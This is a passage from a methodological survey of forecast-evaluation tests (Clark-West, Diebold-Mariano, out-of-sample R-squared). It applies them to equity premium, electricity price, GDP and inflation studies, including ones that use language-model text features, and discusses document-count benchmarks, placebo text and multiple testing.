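Campbell and Thompson replied in 2008 with the out-of-sample R-squared and a way to improve it. They required the forecast premium to be zero or higher, because investors are unlikely to hold risky stocks that they expect to earn less than the interest rate. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* credits this restriction with better performance. If the benchmark, the historical average, is 0.5 percent a month and a regression forecasts −0.4 percent, raising the forecast to zero cuts the difference between them from 0.9 to 0.5, and the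 squared difference from 0.81 to 0.25. If the forecast was negative only because of estimation noise, this removes most of the harm to accuracy.

The restriction also makes the forecasting rule nonlinear, so Clark and McCracken's critical values no longer strictly apply. The problem is probably small when the predictor is useless and the average premium is positive, because the forecasts then settle near that average as the estimation sample grows, and the floor at zero rarely changes them. Campbell and Thompson cite Clark and West's earlier paper on random-walk benchmarks.

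In 2010, David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou instead ran a separate regression for each predictor and averaged the forecasts. Suppose there are ten unrelated predictors. Each would lower the MSPE by 0.1 if its coefficient were known, but estimating the coefficient adds 0.2.

| Forecast | Change in MSPE from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| One predictor | +0.10 |
| All ten in one regression | +1.00 |
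| Average of ten one-predictor forecasts | −0.17 |

Averaging the ten forecasts divides each predictor's contribution by ten, but it also reduces the variance of the noise to a tenth of a single forecast's. The expected adjusted difference is still 0.20 and the squared gap is only 0.03, which leaves a gain of 0.17. Real predictors overlap, so the benefit is usually smaller. A Clark-West test can compare the average with the historical mean because every regression reduces to that mean when its added coefficient is zero.

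Reporting the two measures together has since become common. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), a study of stock-return forecasts, calls both "widely used" and presents the Clark-West statistic as a test of whether the improvement in mean squared error is significant. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses the statistic to test the null hypothesis that the out-of-sample R-squared is zero or negative against the alternative that it is positive. Of that paper's individual predictors, only the dividend-price ratio produced robust forecasts.

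That wording is correct only if the R-squared refers to forecasts with known coefficients. Otherwise, in the GDP application, the test would reject "zero or negative" for a model whose actual R-squared was −1 percent.

Other researchers still test the forecasts as issued. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) compares several models with the historical average, using a rolling window of 400 observations, 487 forecasts and the Diebold-Mariano test. Linear regressions had a negative out-of-sample R-squared for every number of predictors tried. Measured by absolute errors, they beat the historical average only with one or two predictors. Models that forecast the sign and size of returns separately did better. The linear regressions may have done poorly because their predictors were useless or because their coefficients were too noisy, and this kind of test can't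 separate the two explanations.

### Retesting the equity predictors

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested 29 predictors that had appeared after 2008 in 26 papers, along with 17 older ones, on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new predictors were no longer significant even in sample. Half of the remaining ones did poorly out of sample, and a small number still worked reasonably well.

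Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, give results for each predictor with data to 2020. Of the 54 entries in their list, some of which repeat a variable, 38 have a negative out-of-sample R-squared. The table shows six entries.

| Predictor | Data | Full-sample t-statistic | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R-squared |
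|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | Monthly | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.12% |
| Factor from many valuation ratios | Monthly | 3.44 | 1.08 | 0.48 | −2.21% |
| Cyclical consumption | Quarterly | −3.57 | −1.84 | −1.57 | −1.17% |
| Consumption-wealth ratio | Quarterly | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57% |
| Investment-capital ratio | Quarterly | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26% |
| Corporate accruals | Annual | 2.98 | 4.70 | 7.16 | 16.68% |

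Welch and colleagues recommend looking for a significant full-sample coefficient, similar coefficients in the two halves, and a significant, positive out-of-sample R-squared. The investment-capital ratio and accruals come closest to meeting all these conditions, although the accruals data are annual and so provide few forecasts to evaluate.

This checklist can miss cases like cyclical consumption, whose coefficient is significant and nearly the same in both halves, but whose forecasts did worse than the historical average. As with the activity index for GDP, the relationship may be stable and the early estimates noisy, and a Clark-West statistic would help to check this. The consumption-wealth ratio is different because its coefficient changed sign, and the Clark-West adjustment does not remove the resulting errors.

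More cases like the GDP one are hard to find because of how papers report their results. Welch and colleagues put significance stars on the out-of-sample R-squared only when it is positive, and *Ultimate Forward Rate Prediction and its Application to Bond Yield Forecasting* follows a similar rule.

### Electricity prices in Singapore

Electricity prices are much easier to predict than stock returns. Cai and colleagues trained and tuned their models on data from 2003 to 2017 and forecast daily price changes from 2018 to 2023, updating the models every month on a growing sample. Of their 619 features, 560 each multiply one of 35 market variables, such as spare generating capacity, by one of 16 economic, weather and geopolitical indicators.

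The out-of-sample R-squared depends on how the researcher measures the errors. One of Cai and colleagues' benchmarks forecasts that tomorrow's price will equal today's, and another forecasts a return of zero. These are the same forecast, but the researchers measure errors in prices for the first and in log returns for the second.

| Model | R-squared, errors in prices | R-squared, errors in log returns |
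|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| Lasso | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Random forest | 32.7% | 34.7% |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 30.2% | 40.5% |
| Boosted trees | 37.9% | 43.7% |

They attribute the lower figures in the price column to removing the influence of the lagged price, a strong predictor. But the benchmark forecast has not changed, so the difference must come from the units. Squared errors in prices give more weight to days when electricity is expensive. This changes the ranking, since lasso beats least squares in log returns but loses to it in prices. The models were trained to forecast log returns, so the second column is closer to the training objective and a better basis for a one-sided test.

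All the models can produce a zero forecast, so in that sense they nest the benchmark. However, the paper states the alternative hypothesis inconsistently. The notes to its results give a one-sided alternative, that the model has the lower expected squared error, but the appendix gives a two-sided alternative for the same statistic.

The significance marks are also ambiguous. Against an autoregressive benchmark, every model passes one of the two tests at the 1 percent level and fails the other. According to the text, the models pass the Diebold-Mariano test and fail the Clark-West test, but according to the table's notes, the reverse is true. The notes are more plausible because the Clark-West adjustment can only increase the average difference, so a gain that is significant before the adjustment will usually stay significant after it, unless the adjustment also makes the differences much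 more variable. If the notes are right, the gains over the autoregression are not significant by the Diebold-Mariano test, contrary to the paper's summary of its results.

Cai and colleagues also run the Clark-West test between pairs of machine-learning models, treating each model in turn as the benchmark. They describe neural networks of different depths as nested, but the networks use the same features and differ only in architecture and training. All 20 statistics for the five networks are positive and significant at the 1 percent level, so each network beats all the others by this test.

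The networks with three and four hidden layers are the clearest example. The statistic is 4.59 when the three-layer network is the benchmark and 3.32 when the four-layer network is. The Diebold-Mariano statistic for the same pair is −0.07, which means that they were almost exactly equally accurate. Cai and colleagues rank such pairs by which of the two Clark-West statistics is larger. For models 1 and 2, though, the two adjusted differences at each date satisfy

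$$2e_1(e_1-e_2)-2e_2(e_2-e_1)=2\left(e_1^2-e_2^2\right),$$

so comparing their averages only recovers the raw difference in MSPE, which the Diebold-Mariano test already measures.

Two positive statistics suggest that combining the forecasts should help, as with other non-nested models, and the paper's ensembles support this. An equal-weighted average of all 15 models has an R-squared of 42.5 percent in log returns, higher than that of any single network. Giving more weight to accurate models whose forecasts are not too similar raises the R-squared to 51.9 percent.

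None of these comparisons isolates the value of a feature. To measure this, Cai and colleagues retrained one type of boosted-tree model on all 31 combinations of five feature groups (supply, demand, regulation, domestic conditions, and international conditions). They conclude that supply and regulation matter most. Comparing two of these models that differ by one group is close to the intended use of the Clark-West test, although the earlier cautions about tuning and penalties still apply.

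### Machine learning against a Phillips curve

The evidence for machine learning is weaker in *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation. It compares four machine-learning models with a Phillips curve, a regression that links inflation to slack in the economy. The comparison covers three forecast horizons and uses data as they stood when each forecast would have been made. The paper uses the Diebold-Mariano test, which is appropriate because models such as boosted trees generally cannot reproduce a linear regression exactly.

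Only one of the twelve comparisons was significant at the 10 percent level. Gradient boosting beat the Phillips curve six months ahead, with a statistic of −1.67 (negative values favour machine learning here) and a two-sided p-value of 0.097. The two-sided test is the right one because either model could have been more accurate. A one-sided test would have roughly halved the p-value, to just under 0.05. If the two models in each pair were equally accurate, about one of the twelve tests would be expected to reject at this level by chance.

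The paper also compares each model's forecasts from real-time data with its forecasts from revised data. One of these comparisons, for a support vector regression twelve months ahead, looked significant, but the paper discounts it because the difference in losses had almost no variance. Variance degeneracy can therefore cause spurious rejections in practice too, when two sets of forecasts are nearly identical.

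### The limits of a single historical record

With real data, unlike in a simulation, nobody knows whether the benchmark includes enough lags. If one lag of growth is too few, the activity index could be significant partly because it captures information from the missing lags. Repeating the test with more lags in both models is a useful check, but each lag adds another coefficient to estimate from 67 quarters of data.

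Short samples are a bigger obstacle for stock returns. In Clark and West's simulations of a weak but useful predictor, the test rejected at the 10 percent level only about a quarter of the time, even with 720 monthly forecasts (sixty years). With the real dividend-price ratio as the predictor, the statistic was 1.17 after 492 months under the recursive scheme. If the average adjusted difference and its variability stayed the same, the statistic would grow with the square root of the number of forecasts and reach 1.645 in about 2045.

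The relationship may well change before then. In 19 of Welch and colleagues' 54 entries, the coefficient has opposite signs in the two halves of the data. A useless predictor's estimated coefficient would switch sign about half the time by chance, so this doesn't prove that so many relationships changed. Researchers often cannot tell from historical data whether a predictor stopped working or never worked.

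Predictability can also weaken without disappearing. In the electricity study, the boosted trees had an R-squared of 59 percent against the historical mean before the 2021 energy crisis and 39 percent afterwards. The figure for the whole period, about 44 percent, is too low for the years before the crisis and too high for the years after it.

The Clark-West statistic is also based on an average over the evaluation period, so a few dates can dominate it. Suppose the adjusted difference was zero in 76 of 80 quarters and equally large and positive in the other four. The statistic would be about 2.04, almost the same as in the GDP application, but the normal approximation would be unreliable with so few informative quarters. A plot of the running total of the adjusted differences would show four jumps instead of a steady climb. Repeating the test for several sample splits would also show whether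 the result depends on those quarters.

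## Studies that add text-based predictors

Researchers must turn news articles or social-media posts into numbers before using them to forecast. Some methods capture how much people write as well as what they write, so the meaning of a significant result depends heavily on which predictors the benchmark already includes.

### Turning text into numbers

The simplest method is to count all the articles published each day, the articles on one subject, or the uses of particular words. The Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which several studies use for comparison, is a scaled count of articles about policy-related economic uncertainty.

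A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear together, and the attention each group receives each month becomes a predictor. Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong (2023), in *War Discourse and Disaster Premia*, applied a topic model to seven million *New York Times* articles from 160 years. Heavier coverage of war predicted higher stock returns, with an out-of-sample R-squared of 1.35 percent. Adämmer and Schüssler (2019), in *Forecasting the Equity Premium*, extracted topics from more than 700,000 articles and switched between them over time. Their R-squared against the historical mean was 6.52 percent for 1999 to 2018, which is very high for monthly returns. By the earlier formula linking R-squared to directional accuracy, a forecaster would have to predict correctly about two-thirds of the time whether returns would be above average.

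Sentiment scores measure tone. Abeyie, Noonoo and Obijole (2026), in *Narrative Risk and the Equity Premium*, searched newspapers for 124 economic terms, such as "housing" and "default". For each mention, they used a financial word list to score the ten words on either side, adding 1 for every positive word and subtracting 1 for every negative one. They then divided the total by the number of words in the article. A 500-word article that mentions housing once, with three negative words and one positive word nearby, scores −2/500, or −0.004. Scoring words individually leaves out context, so "losses narrowed" would count as bad news if "losses" were listed as negative.

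An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a language model calculates from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The individual numbers have no obvious interpretation, and there are usually too many for an ordinary regression, so researchers condense them first.

A language model can also answer questions about each document, as it did for Kwon and colleagues' inflation index, or fill in a form. In *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, Ning and Zhu (2026) had a model fill in a form for notices from Australia's electricity market operator. From a notice about a possible shortage in Tasmania, for example, the model extracted the region, the hours affected (09:00 to 11:00), the reserve required (177 megawatts) and the reserve available (164 megawatts).

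Many of these measures also depend on the number of documents. Abeyie and colleagues add up the scores of all the articles in a month, so twice as many equally gloomy articles produce a score twice as negative. Their database has about 16,900 articles from the 1970s but 4,730 from the 2010s, partly because digitization is incomplete. This drop in the number of articles would by itself push the later scores towards zero. Medina Magro and Saiz avoid this by dividing their index by the number of relevant articles.

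### Stock returns and the Clark-West test

*ChatGPT and Deepseek* applies the Clark-West test to one text index. The researchers had GPT-3.5 classify front-page *Wall Street Journal* headlines and alerts from 1996 to 2022 by whether they suggested that the market would go up or down. Their predictor is the share of each month's items classified as good news, and the benchmark is the historical average return.

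The good-news share had a significant out-of-sample R-squared of 1.17 percent across 204 monthly forecasts from January 2006 to December 2022. The researchers calculated that an investor with moderate risk aversion would have valued the forecasts at 4.92 percent a year, or 3.55 percent after trading costs. Over the full sample, the R-squared for returns one month ahead was 1.37 percent, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.1.

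The models differ by one coefficient, so this is the kind of comparison the Clark and West test was designed for, and the one-sided alternative is right. But besides the good-news share, the researchers tried the share of bad news and indices from DeepSeek, BERT (an older and much smaller language model) and a word list, none of which predicted returns. With ten independent useless indices, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is about 40 percent. Indices built from the same headlines are correlated, which lowers this chance, though not to 5 percent. The good-news result held with other prompts and with GPT-4, but these checks used the same headlines and returns, so they provide little independent evidence.

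Each test compares an index only with the historical average, so a significant result for ChatGPT's index and an insignificant one for DeepSeek's do not establish that ChatGPT's is better.

*Joint News, Attention Spillover, and Stock Returns* (2017), an earlier application, derives an index of investor attention from a network of news stories. The researchers regressed market returns on the index, re-estimated the regression recursively and used the Clark-West test to compare the forecasts with the historical average. They concluded that the index was a strong predictor and outperformed other measures of attention and news. They also wrote that the Clark-West statistic has a standard normal distribution in large samples, a mistake that only makes their test slightly conservative.

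Abeyie and colleagues had 124 sentiment scores, so they used three methods that can handle many predictors: lasso, a random forest, and elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. From April 1991 to December 2021, a simple average of the three forecasts had an out-of-sample R-squared of 2.90 percent against the historical average. This rose to 3.54 percent when they gave recently accurate models more weight at times when many economic stories were active at once. Lasso selected two or three scores in calm periods and more than 30 in crises.

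They chose the settings for these weights using data from 1996 to 2006, part of the evaluation period, so the 3.54 percent is not entirely out of sample. The method also beat the alternatives in the 189 months after 2006, which is better evidence for the weights. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from tone, because the scores also rise and fall with the number of articles.

### A news indicator for Swiss GDP

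Central banks are interested in news partly because official GDP figures arrive late. In *Measuring economic outlook in the news*, Beck, Eckert and colleagues (2025) developed an indicator for the Swiss National Bank from about 27 million German and French articles. The results here are from the February 2026 version.

Beck and colleagues used a small language model to convert each article into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and a neural network to select the 3.1 million articles about the economy. They then had a larger language model write 128 clearly optimistic articles and 128 clearly pessimistic ones, instead of labelling real articles by hand. They trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart, used it to score the real articles and combined the scores by month. To check the scores, they had two people classify 150 articles as negative, neutral or positive. The people agreed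 with the indicator 81 percent of the time and with each other 79 percent.

The benchmark forecasts year-on-year GDP growth from its latest published value, and the larger model adds the indicator. Beck and colleagues used data from the first quarter of 1999 to the first quarter of 2025. They first estimated the models on eight quarters, then added each new quarter to the estimation sample. The table gives the larger model's mean absolute error divided by the benchmark's, with p-values from a modified Diebold-Mariano test in brackets.

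| Added indicator | Current quarter | Next quarter | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| News indicator | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.05) |
| Word-list sentiment, same articles | 1.00 (0.49) | 0.97 (0.41) | 0.93 (0.30) |
| Policy uncertainty index, same articles | 1.12 (0.09) | 1.11 (0.89) | 1.01 (0.52) |
| Survey of manufacturers | 0.94 (0.22) | 0.85 (0.16) | 0.84 (0.09) |

The p-values appear to come from a one-sided test in favour of the added indicator. A two-sided test would give a p-value close to 1 when the errors are almost equal, but here a ratio of 1.00 has a p-value of 0.49. Two-sided p-values for the news indicator would be about 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. The 0.09 for the policy uncertainty index does not fit the one-sided pattern and may be a mistake.

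The one-sided test is reasonable because the models are nested and, if the errors are symmetric, a useful predictor cannot raise the expected absolute error when the coefficients are known. The unadjusted test is biased against the larger model, especially when estimation starts with only eight quarters of data, so the rejections are more convincing.

All the p-values come from tests of an indicator against the autoregression, so they do not show whether the news indicator beats the word list. Beck and colleagues addressed this with a full-sample regression that also included the manufacturing survey, consumer sentiment and both word-based measures. The news indicator's coefficient was significant at the 1 percent level for forecasts two quarters ahead, with or without the pandemic period. For the current quarter, it was significant only without the pandemic period, and only at the 10 percent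 level.

The gains are also uneven over time. For forecasts two quarters ahead, the indicator helped most during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. In several calm periods it was about as accurate as the autoregression. The average improvement of 20 percent therefore depends heavily on those two crises.

### Federal Reserve headlines and Reddit posts

*The Predictive Power of Fedspeak* (Hallmark and Sokol, 2026), a preliminary paper on the European Central Bank's website, compares its indicator with several benchmarks, whereas the Swiss study uses one very simple benchmark. Hallmark and Sokol computed embeddings for more than 70,000 Bloomberg headlines about the Federal Reserve, averaged them by month, and condensed the averages into ten series that capture over 80 percent of the variation.

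Their plain model forecasts unemployment, consumer prices, petrol prices and the two-year Treasury yield from past values of all four. It is a Bayesian vector autoregression, a set of linear equations with coefficients shrunk towards simple default values. The table gives root mean squared errors, relative to this model's, for forecasts two quarters ahead, made between October 2020 and April 2025.

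| Forecast | Unemployment | Inflation | Two-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model plus headline embeddings | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Plain model plus sentiment score, same headlines | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Plain model plus factors from FRED-MD | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Median professional forecaster | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.12 |

The embeddings reduce the error for unemployment by 26 percent compared with the plain model, but by only about 11 percent compared with the model that adds factors from the FRED-MD database. Professional forecasters did much better than any of these. For inflation, the embeddings have the lowest error of the four models. The sentiment score, which comes from the same headlines, makes unemployment forecasts worse but is the best of the four for the two-year yield. A poor result for one text measure therefore does not mean that the text is uninformative.

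Hallmark and Sokol report no significance tests for these ratios. The sample has only 55 monthly forecast dates, the forecasts overlap, and the period contains a single surge in inflation, so some of the differences may well be due to chance.

In *Reddit's 'pulse' on US inflation*, a Bank of Italy study, Del Monaco, Longo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label posts from economics forums by what people wrote about prices, then turned the labels into monthly indicators. Their benchmarks include autoregressions that already contain household inflation expectations from the Michigan survey and the expectations implied by inflation swaps. The Reddit indicators improved recursive forecasts up to 18 months ahead, which shows that the posts contain information beyond the survey and the swap market. A comparison with past inflation alone could not have shown this. Small language models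 often did nearly as well as much larger ones.

In *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, Boss, Longo and Onorante find that Reddit indicators improve on daily newspaper sentiment and financial variables, especially around the pandemic. The comparison therefore already includes one text-based predictor, newspaper sentiment.

Social media provide a lot of text but short histories. Fan, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series*, collected 119.8 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and kept the 5.79 million about inflation. Their forecasts of Chinese inflation tracked the official figures more closely than an autoregression did. However, the evaluation covers only the 15 months from October 2022 to December 2023, and the large number of posts makes each month's index more precise but does not lengthen the test.

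### How much do document counts explain?

None of these benchmarks includes the number of documents. This matters because news tends to arrive in bursts around unusual events. If a power station fails and ten articles appear, someone could infer trouble from the number of articles without reading them.

Ning and Zhu designed their study of Australian electricity prices around this problem. They compared three models:

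$$N:\ \text{numerical data}, \qquad M:\ N + \text{document counts}, \qquad L:\ M + \text{text features}.$$

The counts cover the same documents as the text features and require no further use of the language model. They include the number of documents for which the model failed to produce a valid record, since long or unusual documents may fail more often. Comparing $M$ with $N$ measures what the counts contribute, and comparing $L$ with $M$ measures what the content adds.

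The first part of the study forecasts hourly prices in three regions for the next 24 hours, using 207 articles from WattClarity, a website about the electricity market. This part covers the 135 days from 19 May to 30 September 2026. The second part forecasts prices 5 to 30 minutes ahead in five regions, using the operator's notices, and covers 61 days in August and September 2026. Ning and Zhu chose periods after the language model's documented knowledge cutoff.

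For each part, they used boosted trees with fixed settings. Because training is partly random, they trained the models three times with different random seeds and averaged the forecasts. They turned the news into embeddings or counts of extracted fields, such as event types and regions. For notices, one set of features describes the events relevant to the forecast period, another counts the messages whose event times overlap that period, and a third is an embedding of all the records so far. The table gives changes in mean absolute error, with p-values from two-sided tests in brackets.

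| Text features | Counts against no text | Features against counts | Features against no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: embeddings | −3.03% (0.004) | −0.53% (0.757) | −3.55% (0.049) |
| News: extracted fields | −3.03% (0.004) | +12.50% (0.049) | +9.09% (0.148) |
| Notices: event states | +0.22% (0.050) | −0.14% (<0.001) | +0.08% (0.506) |
| Notices: overlapping messages | +0.22% (0.050) | −0.00% (0.838) | +0.22% (0.060) |
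| Notices: embeddings | +0.22% (0.050) | −0.52% (<0.001) | −0.30% (0.029) |

The news embeddings give a significant gain of 3.55 percent over the no-text model, but the counts alone achieve 3.03 percent, and the further gain from the content is far from significant. A researcher who compared the embeddings only with the no-text model would miss this and might credit the language model.

The articles may still contain useful information. For one seed, the 95 percent interval for the effect of adding the embeddings to the counts runs from a 3.1 percent reduction in error to a 5.9 percent increase. The extraction was also unreliable, so better extraction might give a different result. When Ning and Zhu checked 20 articles, 17 had at least one extracted element that the source did not support.

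The model with extracted fields did badly partly because of a single day. On 20 July, when more recent articles were available than on any other day, its average error with one seed was 150 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, compared with 12.8 for the model with counts. That day accounts for over a third of its total loss of accuracy with that seed.

For notices, the content of the event states and the embeddings produced small but significant gains over the counts. The largest gain was about 5 Australian cents per megawatt-hour, compared with an average error of more than 9 dollars. The counts made the forecasts slightly worse, so the event states beat the counts but not the no-text model. Two of the three counts were running totals since 2021. By the evaluation period they had risen above every value in the training data, so the trees could not use them to distinguish between days. Using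 counts for the past seven days reduced the harm from 0.22 to 0.08 percent and left the gains from content almost unchanged. Because a poor reference is easy to beat, Ning and Zhu recommend reporting results against both the counts and the no-text model.

Ning and Zhu found no earlier study of text and electricity prices with a matching count-based benchmark. Evidence from other markets is mixed. They cite a study by Bodilsen and Lunde in which the number of overnight news items about a firm helped forecast its volatility, but sentiment added little. They also cite Parvini and Assa's study of agricultural prices, in which language-model features beat news counts.

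### Why the Clark-West formula does not work for absolute errors

Ning and Zhu compare absolute errors, so they could not simply add back the squared gap between the forecasts. In the inflation example at the start, a useless predictor moved the forecast by 0.2 percentage points, which added $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the expected squared error regardless of how variable inflation was. The effect on absolute error depends on that variability.

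Let $g = f_2 - f_1$ be the gap between the two forecasts. If the outcome lies above both or below both, one forecast is closer by exactly $|g|$. A useless predictor is as likely to move the forecast in the right direction as in the wrong one, so these cases would cancel out if the outcome never fell between the forecasts. Sometimes it does, and this takes away some of the cases in which the larger model would have won. For a small gap and benchmark errors with a median of zero, the expected cost is

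$$E|e_2| - E|e_1| \approx |g| \times \Pr(\text{outcome between } f_1 \text{ and } f_2) \approx h(0)\,g^2,$$

where $h(0)$ is the density of the benchmark's errors at zero, a measure of how often it is almost exactly right. With normal errors, a gap of 0.2 adds about 0.03 to the expected absolute error if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only about 0.003 if it is 5. Subtracting 0.04 would be wrong in both cases. It would also mix units, because the squared gap for electricity prices is in squared dollars.

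A researcher could estimate $h(0)$, but for electricity its value changes between quiet and volatile hours. The researcher could instead average $\text{sign}(e_1)(f_2-f_1)$, which replaces the benchmark's error in the Clark-West statistic with its sign. This average should be near zero if the text does not help predict whether the outcome will be above or below the benchmark's forecast. But Clark and West's evidence for the 1.282 cut-off is for models fitted by least squares and compared by squared error, so this statistic would need its own critical values.

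Ning and Zhu instead used the Diebold-Mariano test. The test should be two-sided here, because adding features to boosted trees with fixed settings can easily make them less accurate, as the extracted news fields did. They averaged the errors within each day before testing, so the test for the notices uses 61 daily differences rather than 527,040 separate forecasts, many of which share the same price spike. They also adjusted the p-values at individual seeds because they tested several sets of features. The same adjustment would double the p-value for the extracted news fields from 0.049 to 0.098.

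The results depend on the choice of loss. With one seed, all three sets of notice features significantly reduced the absolute error, but only the overlapping-message features significantly reduced the squared error.

The results also depend on the random seed. The overlapping-message features reduced the absolute error by 0.28 percent with one seed and raised it by 0.30 percent with another, both with p-values below 0.001. The test treats the trained models as fixed, so its p-values don't reflect the randomness of training. Averaging over three seeds helps, but measuring this uncertainty well would take many more.

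### Choosing the benchmark

The same forecasts can look excellent or poor depending on the benchmark. The table compares the news-embedding model, trained with one seed, to five alternatives from Ning and Zhu's study.

| Compared with | Change in mean absolute error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No text | −2.45% | 0.305 |
| Document counts | +1.17% | 0.558 |
| Counts plus word frequencies | −16.49% | 0.046 |
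| Counts plus embeddings of the original articles | −9.70% | 0.071 |
| Regressions on past prices | +25.29% | <0.001 |

The only significant gain is over word frequencies, and it means little because word frequencies made the forecasts 21 percent worse than counts alone. A simple text measure is a useful benchmark only if it is competitive itself. Word frequencies were competitive for notices, where, with the same seed, they cut the error by 0.41 percent relative to the counts, a larger reduction than two of the three sets of language-model features achieved. The notice embeddings still did significantly better than word frequencies.

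The last row uses lasso regressions on prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, with indicators for the day of the week. They beat every news model by a wide margin, so the boosted trees were probably a weak starting point. A better model of past prices might have captured some of the improvement that came from adding article counts.

News may still be useful even though the boosted trees with embeddings did worse than this benchmark. The two models are not nested, and the trees may have done worse because they used the price data badly. To find out whether news improves the benchmark's forecasts, a researcher would have to add news to the benchmark model.

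Each benchmark therefore answers a different question:

| Benchmark | What a significant gain from text suggests |
|---|---|
| Same model without text | Something about the documents helps, possibly only their number or timing |
| Same model with document counts | The content helps as well |
| Same model with word counts or word-list sentiment | The more complex reading of the text is worthwhile |
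| Strong numerical model, with text added | The text contains information that good numerical data do not |

Comparing each text measure separately with a numerical benchmark does not resolve the middle two questions. *Can News Predict the Direction of Oil Price Volatility?* (2025) tests news counts, sentiment scores and embeddings one at a time against a model of past volatility. This shows how well each measure does by itself, but not whether embeddings add anything to counts. Testing that requires a benchmark that includes counts and a larger model that includes both counts and embeddings.

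Two studies compared news with more demanding numerical benchmarks. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020), in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, compared 22.5 million news articles with the FRED-MD database and found that the news contained information the database did not, especially about consumption. Calomiris, Cakir Melek and Mamaysky (2026), in *Big Data Meets the Turbulent Oil Market*, found that their news measures contained information about the oil market that existing text and numerical variables did not.

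### Placebo text

Even a gain over document counts may not come from information in the documents about the period being forecast. Text features add many columns to a model, and some may change slowly enough to stand in for the date. The notice embedding, for example, averages over every record since 2021, and only 3.4 percent of the records arrived during the evaluation period.

To check for this, Ning and Zhu used time-shifted placebos. They replaced the documents available at each forecast date with those available 28 days earlier and moved the dates in them forward by 28 days. They then rebuilt the counts and features and retrained the model, leaving the prices and other numerical data unchanged. A forecast for 29 August, for example, would use the notices from 1 August as though they were new.

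The placebo has realistic wording, the same bursts of activity and the same number of columns, but the events no longer match the prices. If the real text does no better than the placebo, its apparent gain probably comes from something else. Randomly shuffling the documents would also break the link with prices, but it is a less demanding comparison because it would also destroy the bursts and slow changes.

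| Real text compared with its placebo | Change in mean absolute error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Notice embeddings, original counts | −0.75% | <0.001 |
| Notice embeddings, seven-day counts | +0.04% | 0.726 |
| Operator's price forecast plus notice counts and event states | +0.26% | <0.001 |
| News embeddings | −4.37% | 0.253 |

The notice embeddings beat their placebo with one set of counts but not with the other, so it is unclear whether their content matters. The third row starts from a stronger model that includes the operator's own price forecasts. Adding notice counts and event states reduced its error by a significant 0.79 percent, but the placebo, which used text from 28 days earlier, reduced it more. Without the placebo, the result would have looked like good evidence that notices improve on the operator's forecasts.

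The article counts did better. With the same seed, the real counts reduced the error by 3.58 percent compared with the no-text model, while counts from 28 days earlier raised it by 1.52 percent, an increase that was not significant. The gain from counting articles therefore seems to depend on when they appeared.

Shifting the text once provides only one placebo, and the notice comparisons cover just 38 days. A shortage that lasts for weeks could also make month-old text informative, and the comparison would then understate the value of current text. Repeating the exercise with several shifts would show how much the placebo results vary by chance. Researchers can do the same with a text index in a linear regression by comparing its Clark-West statistic with those from shifted versions of the index.

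## When the evaluation data are not truly unseen

An out-of-sample test assumes that outcomes in the evaluation period did not influence the forecasts, but holding back data does not guarantee this. A researcher can try many predictors and report the one that did best on the held-back data, or build a predictor with a language model whose training text describes the outcomes being forecast. In both cases the researcher can calculate the p-value correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

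### Trying many predictors

Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless features, one at a time, against the same autoregression. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of a false rejection, the chance that at least one feature passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64 .$$

In 20 independent tests of useless features at the 10 percent level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 88 percent. Normal critical values make the Clark-West test slightly conservative, but even with the median size of 4.1 percent from Clark and West's simulations, the chance is about 57 percent. It is lower when the features are correlated, as with 20 versions of one news index.

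The Clark-West adjustment does not address this problem. It brings the average statistic for each useless feature close to zero, but the largest of 20 independent standard normal values averages about 1.87, above the 5 percent cut-off of 1.645. The unadjusted test happens to give more protection, because its median size in the same simulations was only 0.3 percent. Twenty attempts with the unadjusted test would produce at least one false rejection about 6 percent of the time, although it would also miss most weak but useful features.

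Researchers also search over lags, sample periods, prompts and model settings. Tuning a learner by cross-validation within the estimation data doesn't compromise the evaluation data, because it doesn't use outcomes from the evaluation period. Changing the settings after seeing the evaluation results counts as searching, because the choice then depends on those outcomes.

The simplest remedy is a higher cut-off. For 20 independent tests, a cut-off of 2.80 keeps the overall false rejection rate at 5 percent. That cut-off is stricter than necessary when the features are correlated, so econometricians have developed tests that take the correlation into account.

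### Testing the best of several models

Hubrich and West (2009), in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, compare one benchmark with several larger models that contain it. They calculate a Clark-West statistic for each larger model and keep the largest statistic. The null hypothesis is that none of the added predictors has population predictive content, and the alternative is that at least one does, so the test remains one-sided.

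The critical value comes from a short simulation. The researcher estimates the correlations between the statistics, draws 50,000 sets of normal variables with those correlations and records the largest value in each set. The 90 percent quantile of these values is the cut-off for a 10 percent test. No model has to be re-estimated. With two larger models, the cut-off depends only on the correlation between their statistics:

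| Correlation | 10% level | 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.282 | 1.645 |
| 0.8 | 1.493 | 1.846 |
| 0.4 | 1.594 | 1.929 |
| 0 | 1.632 | 1.955 |

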